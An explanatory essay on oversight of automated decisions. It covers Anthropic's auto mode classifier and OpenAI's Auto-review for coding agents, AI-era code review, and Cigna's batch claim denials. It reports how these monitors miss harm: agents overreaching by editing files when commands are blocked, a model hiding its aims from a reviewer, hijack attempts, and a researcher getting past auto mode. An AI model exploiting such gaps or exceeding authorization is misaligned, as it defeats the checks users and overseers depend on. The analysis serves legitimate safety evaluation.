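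Screeners at the European airport in the study found 88% of the planted threats on average. That may overstate how well they would find real ones. Fifty-one screeners rated a sample of the images, and by their ratings 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Such problems affected 65% of the threats added to loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of those added to bags.

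Becker and colleagues tested whether planting targets improves detection. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 trials, a tenth of which contained a T. Adding 50 planted targets, or a block of 50 trials in which half had targets, made students better at finding the real ones. Both additions came with feedback after each answer. In a later experiment with 32 people, planted targets raised the share of real targets found from 68.0% to 75.6%, without a significant change in false alarms.

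The benefit didn't extend to other targets. In a second experiment, people looked for both Ts and Os. When every planted target was the same letter, people got better at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in the later experiment suggested this was because people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen planted most often.

Other evidence is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier study by Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting test cases did no better at detecting cancer than having two people read each scan.

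For coding agents, these results suggest that planted commands would have to closely resemble the real dangers and cover many kinds of them. A developer who gets used to spotting planted deletion commands might still approve a command that sends passwords to a stranger. Becker and colleagues added one planted trial for every five real ones. At that rate, a developer with 100 real prompts a day would also have to review 20 fake ones.

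Planting far fewer fake dangerous commands would probably do little to keep developers attentive, but it would let a company measure how often they catch dangerous commands. If a company showed each of its 50 developers one fake prompt a month, it would have 50 results after the first month, enough to distinguish a team that catches most dangerous commands from one that catches about one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did.

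## Replacing the human approver with a model

If people stop only about one dangerous command in seven, the maker of a coding agent can have a second model judge the commands instead. Anthropic's auto mode, which does this, caught 89% of dangerous commands in the experiment with paid testers, and its catch rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. A model also needs almost no human labor and answers in seconds, so by the earlier cost calculation even a mediocre reviewer is worth having. The remaining questions are how many harmful actions it misses and whether anyone would notice.

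### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's design post and its later documentation describe these steps:

1. If an action matches a rule the user has set, Claude Code allows it, refuses it or asks, as the rule directs. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to permit almost anything, such as "allow every Python command", but keeps narrow ones, such as "allow this test".
2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder go ahead without review, with a few exceptions such as protected files.
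3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, a model that allows or blocks each action. This includes most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the folder.
4. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word answer and has instructions to block when in doubt. If it blocks, a second stage looks at the same material again and reasons in writing before answering.
5. A blocked action doesn't run. The agent receives a reason and usually tries something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

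Edits inside the project skip the classifier because developers can usually inspect and undo them with version control. Commands that match narrow rules also skip it, and Anthropic warns that such a rule may match the start of a command and let through a destructive ending the user never considered. An optional setting closes this gap by sending nearly every shell command to the classifier, but it adds delay.

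Like Citigroup's trading system, auto mode has hard and soft blocks. By default, sending private data to an outsider is a hard block, so the classifier won't approve it even if the user asks. Users can lift a soft block only by asking for the specific action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" doesn't authorize a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does. This is a better override than Citigroup's, where one click dismissed 711 warnings.

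### Hiding the agent's explanations

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Claude Code removes the agent's stated reasons from the classifier's input, along with whatever the agent read in files and on web pages. Anthropic was worried that an agent might talk the classifier into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already agreed. Hostile instructions on a web page could also mislead the classifier if it read the page.

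In Anthropic's tests, the classifier did worse on a set of overreaching actions when it was given the agent's text and the results of the agent's actions. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the agent's actions, without the user's messages, but it then blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

In Drexler's open agency, by contrast, a plan may be rejected because it is poorly explained. Both approaches make sense for what they review. A reviewer can't judge a plan for a factory without knowing the reasons behind it, but a command that deletes a database has the same effect whatever the agent's reasons were. Hiding explanations from the classifier does have a drawback. If an agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the name or invented it.

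### What 52 cases can establish

Anthropic published these error rates in March 2026:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage reviews only the actions that the first stage blocked, so it can clear false alarms or wrongly allow harmful actions, but it can't add false alarms or catch what the first stage missed. Without it, auto mode would have repeatedly handed decisions back to the user. At a false alarm rate of 8.5%, an agent doing harmless work would reach 20 blocks after about 235 actions on average, compared with about 5,000 actions at 0.4%.

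Whether the extra misses are worth it depends on the damage they do. Suppose one action in 2,000 is dangerous. The second stage then lets through one more dangerous action for roughly every 1,600 false alarms it removes. If each false alarm costs $1 in delay, the second stage is worthwhile as long as the average miss does less than about $1,600 of damage. That may be true for work on a developer's own files but is unlikely for a company's live database.

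The 17% figure corresponds to nine misses in 52 cases. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%. The 6.6% figure doesn't correspond to a whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. It may be an average of several runs, but Anthropic doesn't explain it. Anthropic also tuned the first stage on these cases, so that stage would probably do worse on new ones.

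The cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or a later check flagged it, so the sample contains no dangers that both missed. A larger sample collected the same way would have the same gap.

The 52 cases are enough to show that misses aren't flukes, and they helped Anthropic find a cause. In most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action.

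### From optional preview to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an optional preview for team accounts. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments, where a mistake can do little damage. By 10 July, all Claude Code users could turn it on, and on 14 August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that it would become the default in most Claude apps the following week. By November, it was the default on every plan for Claude Code in a terminal or the VS Code editor, except in organizations with special settings for health data.

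A default mostly affects people who never read Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand, but some people do follow it. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's site, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each action himself when Claude is working on production systems. A manager at Garner Health doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people.

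Some of those people had not been approving commands before. Anthropic reported in August that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Auto mode adds a review for users who switch from that setting.

The rules have also changed since March. The classifier originally blocked agents from sending code straight to a project's main branch but now allows it by default. An unattended run used to stop after repeated blocks, and now it continues without the blocked action. But the published list of blocked actions has grown much longer, and it includes merging code that no human has approved. Review has become looser in some ways and stricter in others, and Anthropic can change it for everyone by editing a list that few users will read.

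Users' choice of mode could distort Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, in which 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions contained serious unrequested harm. If many people switch to manual approval for production systems, as the Gusto engineer does, the manual group will contain more of the work where mistakes are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But people leave auto mode running for longer, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each session.

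The percentages could also mislead because they are shares of flagged sessions rather than of all sessions. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, of which 63 contained serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the results would be 6.3% and 2.4% even though the modes were equally safe. Anthropic gave no session counts, so outsiders can't rule this out. Assigning users to a mode at random and counting harm across all their sessions would show whether one mode is safer.

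### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar feature, Auto-review, for its agent Codex in April 2026. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) explains that Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit files in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't reach the network. Codex needs approval only to act outside the sandbox, and under Auto-review a separate Codex agent gives or refuses that approval.

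OpenAI illustrates this with 10,000 actions from its own use. Codex carried out 9,280 of them inside the sandbox. Manual approval would have interrupted the user for each of the other 720. Auto-review approved 713 of those and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and asked the user after the other three.

Most of the protection here comes from the sandbox, which doesn't depend on anyone's judgment. It blocks network requests however harmless they look. But Auto-review never examines what Codex does inside the sandbox, and auto mode has a similar gap for edits inside the project folder.

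Auto-review caught 90.3% of OpenAI's synthetic cases of overreach. Auto mode caught 83% of Anthropic's 52 cases, but those came from real sessions, so the two figures don't show which reviewer is better. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests. OpenAI compared these decisions with users' own approvals, so the figure mainly shows that the model agrees with users. If some of those users approved requests by reflex, the model may be agreeing with their mistakes.

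Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review does not guarantee security. They also say it does not defend against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox.

### Independent tests

*SteerBench-Work* (2026) notes that neither company released an open set of test cases based on real incidents, so outside researchers have had to build their own.

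Ji, Li and colleagues published the first independent test of auto mode, *Measuring the Permission Gate*, in April 2026. They wrote 128 requests with a clear purpose but unclear limits, such as a request for a cleanup that doesn't say how much to delete. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorized. One reason is that the classifier never checks edits inside the project folder, which made up 37% of all the changes. When the usual command wasn't available, agents often got the same effect by editing files. The classifier also missed 70% of the overreaching actions it did check, and it blocked 32% of the acceptable ones.

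The researchers deliberately chose hard cases and say their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. But real users often give vague instructions, and Anthropic had itself found that the classifier was weak at judging what a user has agreed to.

Sharma, Lin and colleagues (*Ajar*, September 2026) tested how much auto mode allows beyond what a task needs. In one task, the agent had to raise a rent payment to 1,200. The researchers also had it propose calls the task didn't need, such as paying the wrong amount or paying a stranger, and recorded which ones auto mode allowed. Across all tasks, auto mode allowed 30% of the unneeded calls, weighted by potential harm. Four research systems running on the same model allowed between 8% and 11%.

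Auto mode also refused the fewest legitimate calls, at most 2.5%, while the research systems refused between 5% and 32%. Anthropic built it to stop destructive or out-of-bounds actions, not every unnecessary one, so some of this permissiveness is deliberate. One would also expect it in a product whose users can turn off a check that annoys them. But a stricter check doesn't have to keep agents from finishing tasks. With Progent, one of the research systems, agents completed as many tasks as they did with no check.

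Sharma and colleagues also repeated the test with identical inputs, and about 5% of auto mode's verdicts changed, which wouldn't happen with a fixed numerical limit.

Tests with deliberate attacks have given mixed results. Apollo Research, a safety company, supplied successful attacks, and after Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude with hostile content succeeded in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks turned off, so the result is mostly due to the models rather than the reviewer. Willison (2026) wanted more independent confirmation. Later in August, the security researcher wunderwuzzi (2026) reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* getting past auto mode in most of a small number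 of attempts.

### Letting the reviewer see what a command does

A model that reads only the command cannot tell what it will do, and neither can a user shown "python3 setup.py". The command "make clean" may delete only temporary files in one project but delete the source code and its history in another.

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents Caper, a system that first runs each command in a sealed environment. Caper then gives an approving model a short report of the files the command changed, the secrets it read and what it tried to send. If the model refuses, Caper restores everything to its earlier state.

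The researchers ran 682 tasks in which an agent could easily do harm. In Claude Code, harm occurred in 14.8% of the tasks with auto mode and in 10.0% when Caper replaced auto mode's classifier. In the researchers' own software, harm occurred in 19.7% of the tasks with no approval and in 6.7% with Caper. In another 102 tasks, the researchers hid the harm inside a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. In Claude Code, auto mode let harm through in 62.7% of these tasks and Caper in 6.9%.

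These figures don't measure Anthropic's product as sold, because the researchers ran auto mode's classifier on an OpenAI model with another company's agent. But Caper used the same OpenAI model, so the difference between the two still suggests that information matters a great deal. Caper also blocked only 1% of harmless tasks that looked identical to the dangerous ones, whereas its approving model blocked 62% of them without the report.

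The better review cost 1.9 cents per task instead of 1.7, and running each approved command in the sealed environment added about half a second. In the earlier cost calculation, the better review greatly raises d and barely changes c or t. The method works only for effects that a computer can undo, so the researchers had to cut off the network. They also didn't test it against attackers who knew how it worked.

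### What planner and reviewer both miss

Auto mode's classifier normally runs on Claude Sonnet 5. If that model isn't available, Claude Code usually falls back on the model doing the work, according to Anthropic. The same model then writes and reviews the commands, though the review excludes its explanations, so the two roles nearly merge. Even when the two models differ, they come from the same maker, so Catalini and colleagues' warning about shared blind spots applies.

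A reviewer from another company would help with some errors. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gave eight automatic reviewers the same 160 questions about whether an action was authorized. Two made no errors, and the other six failed in different ways, including one that allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. A second reviewer of a different design could therefore catch some cases in which the first misjudges the user's consent, but blocking whenever either objects would also cause more false alarms.

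Using a reviewing model from a different company than the agent's doesn't help when both models lack the same information. In the Caper experiment, the agent and the classifier came from different companies, but the classifier still missed most of the hidden harm. Both models had access to the command but not to what it would do.

Anthropic makes the planner and the reviewer, sells them together and publishes most of the evidence that they are safe. It reports that business users of auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed sets of code changes, and that Claude works nine times as long between interruptions. Users notice false alarms at once but may not discover a miss for months, so a seller has more reason to reduce false alarms than misses. Anthropic did publish the unflattering 17% figure, but it has also cited blocks in about 10% of Gusto's sessions as evidence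 that the classifier is "doing real work". At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, a session of 26 harmless actions would have a 10% chance of at least one block, so false alarms alone could produce that result.

The testers would have added almost nothing to auto mode's catch rate, so removing human approvers directly reduces safety only a little. The bigger loss is evidence about which actions are dangerous. Some of Anthropic's 52 test cases exist because an employee refused an action, and auto mode is now the default for Anthropic's own staff too. As people refuse fewer actions, the company will have fewer real examples of danger that come from outside its models. It could replace them by having people audit finished sessions, including those in which the classifier blocked nothing, and by planting dangerous commands, as airports plant fake threats.

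## Software code review after code became cheap to produce

Permission prompts and auto mode check a coding agent's commands while it works. The finished code usually goes through a separate check called code review. The author, whether a programmer or an agent, submits proposed changes as a pull request. A colleague reads it and may ask for corrections. The author can merge the changes into the shared program only after the colleague approves them. Unlike someone answering a permission prompt, the reviewer can spend an hour on a pull request while the author works on something else.

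This arrangement suited a time when writing code took longer than reading it. The programmer Armin Ronacher recalls in *The Final Bottleneck* that in teams where people did both, nobody felt they should program more slowly. AI now writes more than half of the code developers merge, according to DX's *AI in engineering* (2026).

Suppose one reviewer can review ten pull requests in an eight-hour day and receives 4.5 a day. By the queue formula given earlier, the average pull request clears review in about an hour and a half. If AI doubles the team's output to nine a day, the average time rises to a full working day, more than five times as long. If the AI-written changes also take longer to read, and the reviewer can finish only nine a day, the backlog grows without limit. The team then has to find more reviewers, submit less code or review less of it.

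### A company that set out to double its output

One mid-sized software company mostly reviewed less. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyzed its records. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company put no limit on spending for AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer submitted 44 pull requests a month, up from 21, and the company's total volume had grown 3.1 times. The number of reviewers had grown only 1.5 times, so the average load per reviewer roughly doubled.

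| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

On these figures, reviewers did no less than before. The number of pull requests with a human reviewer's comment rose by about two-thirds, slightly faster than the number of reviewers. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three a month and approved twice as many without comment. But the total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%, so the number of unreviewed pull requests grew roughly ninefold.

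Careful review also stayed slow. Among pull requests that got a human comment, the slowest tenth at first took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked at 114 hours and was about 73 in 2026. The delay across all pull requests fell in 2026, but only because more of them skipped careful review. Late in the period, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval.

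He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature. So the missing reviews might not have caught many problems. But these measures would not detect security holes, outages or code that is hard to maintain, and the study had no data on any of them. The company's target, merged pull requests, did not show that review had changed.

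### What the vendors measured

Other companies show longer waits too, but the largest datasets belong to vendors such as Faros, which sells software for measuring engineering teams. Its *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) covers 22,000 developers and compares each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest. In the high-use quarters, the median wait for a first review was 157% longer and the median time in review was 442% longer, while merged pull requests per developer were only 16% higher.

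Faros also reports a 31% increase in pull requests merged without any review, but it doesn't give the share of all pull requests that were merged this way. If 10% had gone unreviewed before, a 31% rise in that share would bring it to about 13%.

The report's most alarming number, a 243% rise in incidents per pull request, is hard to reconcile with the others. Monthly incidents rose 58%, so if merges rose 16%, incidents per merge should have risen by about 36%. The figures may come from different sets of companies, since Faros included any measure with data from at least six.

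LinearB sells AI code review and software that routes pull requests to reviewers. LinearB's *2026 Software Engineering Benchmarks Report* (2026) draws on 8.1 million pull requests. These are 75th percentiles, so three-quarters of pull requests were smaller or faster:

| Who wrote it | Lines changed | Wait for a reviewer | Time in review |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent | 293 | 17.6 hours | 6.4 hours |
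| A person with AI help | 408 | 8.3 hours | 3.2 hours |
| A person without AI | 157 | 3.4 hours | 4.2 hours |

Reviewers seem to have skimmed the changes in the second row, which were 2.6 times as large as unassisted ones but spent less time in review. One engineering leader told LinearB that more code was reaching production without proper review, and called this "rubber stamping".

The long wait for agents' work is harder to interpret. Teams merged only 33% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, compared with 84% of those that people wrote by hand. LinearB notes that agents often get low-priority tasks and that nobody may be pushing to finish them, so many of these pull requests probably waited because no one wanted them. LinearB advertises the report by claiming that reviewers handle AI pull requests twice as fast once they start, but the report's figures show that agents' pull requests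 take longer.

DORA, a Google research program on software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 people in 2025 (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*). It found that AI increased the amount of software teams delivered but often reduced stability (Harvey, 2025, *DORA 2025*). DORA concluded that good engineering practices protect teams from this loss of stability. Faros agrees that output rose and reliability fell, but disputes that good practices protect teams. It argues that surveys record how developers feel, and that its own data show strong teams deteriorating too.

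### Agents' pull requests on GitHub

Academic researchers have mostly used AIDev, a public collection of 932,791 pull requests that agents submitted on the code-hosting site GitHub. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) describes a more detailed subset of 33,596, from projects that at least 100 users had bookmarked with a star.

Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of the pull requests in this subset had no recorded review. AI alone reviewed most of the others, and humans helped review only 16% of the total. The share without human review was therefore 84%, though *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites it as 61%.

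Projects that received pull requests from both AI agents and people reviewed the two at similar rates. 29% of agents' pull requests and 35% of people's had no review. By Duma and colleagues' counts, a human reviewed about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the people's. But about a quarter of the human reviewers' comments on agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% on people's work.

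The results also depend heavily on what counts as review. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked at 11,048 closed agent pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and found that only 11% had no human comment. A maintainer who reads a change and merges it without commenting leaves no record of the review.

*From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) studied a million reviewed pull requests in 207 projects. In most of the projects, reviews started by an AI agent reached a decision faster than human-only reviews. Typically, the agent posted a summary and a person replied with one short comment. One person wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me," and the project merged the change.

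The study also reports more warning signs of poor review when AI took part. The increase came mainly from "review buddies", where the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI tool that reviews everything will trigger this sign however well it reviews, so the increase is weaker evidence of poor review than it seems.

### OpenAI: merging first

A team at OpenAI made human review optional. From late August 2025, three engineers, later seven, built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Lopopolo (2026), a member of the team, reports in *Harness engineering* that within five months OpenAI's agent Codex had written about a million lines and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

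An engineer describes a task, and Codex writes the code and reviews it. Codex then asks other agents for reviews and revises the code until they all approve it. It often merges the pull request itself. Few checks can block a merge, and if a test fails only intermittently, the team often reruns it later instead of delaying the change. Lopopolo explains that when agents produce far more than people have time to read, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He concedes that this would be "irresponsible in a low-throughput environment."

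The second half of that reasoning is sound, because a day's delay holds up more work when an agent could have built several further changes on top of the first one. Fast agents also make corrections cheaper to write, but they don't reduce the damage a mistake does before someone notices it. A leaked customer database does the same harm whether a team merges three pull requests a day or 300. The policy was reasonable because the product was a test version with hundreds of users inside OpenAI, so most mistakes could do little harm. That justification would not apply to a bank with equally fast agents.

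Merging first also created cleanup work. The engineers used to spend every Friday, a fifth of their week, cleaning up what they called "AI slop". They then wrote their standards into the project as rules, and background agents now look for violations and propose small repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. Custom programs also enforce fixed boundaries between parts of the product. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know whether the design will stay coherent over several years. The post gives no figures for bugs or outages, so outsiders can't tell how much harm the lack of human review caused.

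### Anthropic: AI comments, human approval

Anthropic kept human approval and added AI reviewers. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (March 2026) says that code output per engineer had tripled in a year and that review had become a bottleneck, with many pull requests getting "skims rather than deep reads".

For each pull request, Anthropic's Code Review tool starts several agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining problems by severity. The tool can't approve a change. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25 on average. After the company began using it on nearly every pull request, the share with substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%. In one case it caught a one-line change that would have broken a service's login system, and the engineer said afterward that they wouldn't have caught it.

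The 54% includes the tool's own comments, so it doesn't show that people were reading more closely. They may have been reading less, as happened at the company studied by He and colleagues, where AI reviews multiplied while human comments became rarer. Anthropic also reports that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as wrong. This is encouraging, but engineers may ignore a bad comment without marking it, and Anthropic doesn't report how often the tool misses problems.

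The price is reasonable for important code. A $20 review costs as much as 15 minutes of an engineer's time at $80 an hour, and the 20-minute wait is short compared with the hours pull requests wait for a person. But InfoQ's *Anthropic Introduces Agent-Based Code Review for Claude Code* quotes doubts about whether teams with many pull requests could afford it. At the OpenAI team's rate of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, reviews would cost about $70 a day for each engineer. Another critic objected that Claude was reviewing code Claude had written, which raises the same problem of shared blind spots as auto mode.

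It is still unclear how much AI-written code people read at the large labs. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) reports that by December 2025 Codex reviewed every internal pull request at OpenAI, while humans remained "fully accountable for every line that ships". Two months later Lopopolo described a team whose engineers didn't have to read any of the code it shipped. Zhong, Noei and colleagues cite a figure of 75% for the share of new code at Google that AI generates. Anthropic said in March that a person still approved each change. None of these statements gives the share of merged code that someone has read, and an engineer can be accountable for code, or approve it, without reading it.

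### Did slow approval ever catch much?

Losing human approval would matter less if it had never prevented many failures. *Accelerate*, a 2018 book by Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble and Gene Kim, is the usual source for the view that it prevented few. The book analyzed surveys from 2014 to 2017 and found that teams that needed approval from someone outside the team, such as a manager or a "change advisory board", delivered changes more slowly and took longer to recover from failures. Their changes failed as often as other teams' changes. *Accelerate* called such approval "worse than having no change approval process at all", as quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*. DORA, which grew out of the same research, repeats the finding in *Streamlining change approval*.

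High Scalability's *The Swedbank Outage shows that Change Controls don't work* (2023) cites a review of firms by the FCA, one of the regulators that fined Citigroup. Change-approval boards at those firms approved more than 90% of major changes, and some rejected none during 2019. A board may still deter careless work, so High Scalability goes too far in concluding that a board that approves everything isn't a control.

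The survey finding is only a correlation. Octopus Deploy's *Change Advisory Boards Don't Work*, though it opposes the boards, mentions that companies sometimes create them after a series of failures. If failure-prone companies are more likely to have boards, a board that prevented some failures could appear to have no effect. Forrester's *The New Change Management* reports that sending every change to a board did not improve reliability, but that managing changes effectively was strongly correlated with reliability.

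The finding mainly concerns outsiders, who may know little about the code. A colleague who works on the same program can judge a change better and sooner. Zhong, Noei and colleagues cite earlier research that found more defects after release in software that few people had helped review.

Review also has benefits that a count of failures doesn't measure. Research cited by He and colleagues shows that it spreads knowledge, because the reviewer learns how a part of the program works and can repair it when the author is away. It also makes fraud harder, which is why some regulations require someone other than the author to approve a change. Ronacher is mainly concerned about responsibility. In his view, machines can't be accountable, so somebody has to understand what they produce, yet he keeps hearing from people who no longer know what is in their own code.

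An AI reviewer can find bugs without doing any of this. The OpenAI team responded by writing down in the project any information an agent might need, so that agents could maintain the code instead of people. This may work as long as the agents can fix whatever breaks, but if they can't, the engineers will have to learn the code during an outage.

### Ways to shorten the queue

Some open-source projects accept fewer contributions. OpenClaw, an AI agent project, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when Ronacher wrote. Another project, Pi, automatically closes pull requests from anyone its maintainers don't already trust. This keeps review as careful as before but loses some good contributions. Volunteers can do this because they have no obligation to strangers. A company that has just told its engineers to double their output is unlikely to reject half of it.

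It is easier to persuade managers to accept smaller code changes, and Faros recommends size limits for agents after finding that the average pull request grew by 51%. Anthropic's figures offer some support. Its reviewing agents found an average of 7.5 problems in changes of over 1,000 lines, or less than 0.75 per 100 lines. They found an average of 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines, or more than one per 100 lines. The agents may be missing more in large changes, although small changes could contain more errors per line. But splitting a change doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and each piece needs its own approval.

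A team can also require evidence that code works before anyone reviews it. Faros wants agents to pass a set of tests before they open a pull request, and the OpenAI team has Codex record one video of a bug and another of the repaired program. This moves work from the reviewer to the agent, which costs little to run, and software can enforce the requirement however busy people are. But an agent that misunderstands a task can write tests containing the same misunderstanding, so people need to decide what the tests should establish. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) describes organizations being urged to do something similar by having people review specifications and plans before an agent writes the code. Drexler's open agency depends on this kind of review, and a plan takes much less time to read than the resulting code.

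Having an AI review code first is the most popular response, but it doesn't reliably save time. In LeadDev's survey, 29% of respondents said that reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they were quicker, and 47% saw no change. An AI reviewer that finds real bugs is still worth having, but the person who approves the change may rely on its summary, as the commenter who couldn't reproduce the bug seems to have done. A team could measure how often this happens by planting errors that the summary leaves out and counting how many the approver misses.

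Merging first and fixing later eliminates the wait for review. It suits a test product whose changes are easy to undo, if someone has time set aside to look for mistakes. The OpenAI team used Fridays for this, and later cleanup agents. A team that drops review to meet a deadline will be tempted to drop the cleanup as well when the next deadline comes.

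## Health insurance: sign-off in seconds and audits after payment

American health insurers can check a treatment before the doctor provides it, afterward but before paying the bill, or after paying. Many states require a doctor working for the insurer to review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. Doctors' time is expensive and many of the bills are small, so insurers have a reason to use as little of that time as the law allows, even though these doctors don't have to decide within seconds, as a Patriot crew's commander might.

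### Cigna: 1.2 seconds per denial

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described Cigna's PxDx system, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna covers or administers health plans for 18 million people. PxDx lists the conditions for which Cigna accepts each test or treatment. If a claim doesn't match the list, the software marks it for denial, and a company doctor signs the denials in batches. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Former employees said the doctors saw no patient records.

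Company documents showed more than 300,000 of these denials in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken 50,000 hours, or roughly 150 doctors working full-time for those two months. One medical director denied 121,000 claims in that period, about a week's work at the average speed.

Before PxDx, Cigna often paid small claims without careful review, because a normal denial, with a nurse screening the claim and a doctor reviewing it, could cost a few hundred dollars. In 2014 it considered adding a test of the nervous system to the PxDx list. It estimated that it would refuse 17,800 claims a year it had been paying and save $2.4 million, or about $135 per refused claim. Even at $200 per review, careful denials would have cost more than they saved. PxDx therefore let Cigna refuse claims it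 used to pay, still without careful review, and the patient bears the loss when a refusal is wrong.

Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, appealed after Cigna called his $350 blood test unnecessary, although it had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna rejected the appeal because his records showed no earlier deficiency. An outside reviewer overruled the company seven months after the test. Few people would go to that trouble for $350, so the number of successful appeals is a poor measure of how many denials were wrong.

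According to ProPublica, a congressional committee later noted that patients in Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals of advance approval and won about 80% of those appeals. The 80% figure isn't the error rate for PxDx, because the plans were different and people probably appeal the worst decisions. If 5% of PxDx patients appealed and 80% of them won, Cigna would still keep the savings from 96% of its denials, whether they were right or wrong.

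Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that PxDx existed to speed up payment for routine screenings, that it was "incorrect" to describe doctors as rejecting claims without examining them, and that, because the reviews came after treatment, nobody lost care. Alan Muney, who led the team that built PxDx, defended it as a cheap way to identify claims that Cigna had a right to refuse. He said that reviewing each one by hand would mean hiring many more doctors.

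Software can compare two billing codes, as a broker's software compares an order with a limit. But whether a patient needed a test often depends on facts that aren't in the codes. Medicare's automatic system for wrongly coded claims doesn't refuse payment on medical grounds.

Patients sued Cigna in California in 2023. In 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed their claims for denied benefits but allowed them to amend those claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reported that he let at least some of the plaintiffs pursue claims for breach of fiduciary duty and unfair competition, given Cigna's own requirement that a doctor evaluate the need for care. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm"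 and denied that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefits.

By August 2026 two named plaintiffs remained and Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. In a *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides proposed to argue between October 2026 and March 2027 over whether the case can proceed as a class action. The California trial was set for 30 November 2027, so a ruling on whether signing in batches counts as a doctor's review may be a long way off. A second class action over PxDx is under way in Connecticut.

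### Laws that require a clinician to decide

The year after ProPublica's report, the California Legislature passed *California SB 1120* (2024), the best-known law on this problem. It covers reviews before, during and after treatment. Only a licensed physician or another competent licensed professional may decide whether care is medically necessary, and AI tools may not deny, delay or modify care on the basis of medical necessity, as the law firm Proskauer (2024) explains. The decision must also rest on the patient's own medical information and not "solely on a group dataset", according to Law360's *A Look At Calif.'s New AI Law For Health Insurers*.

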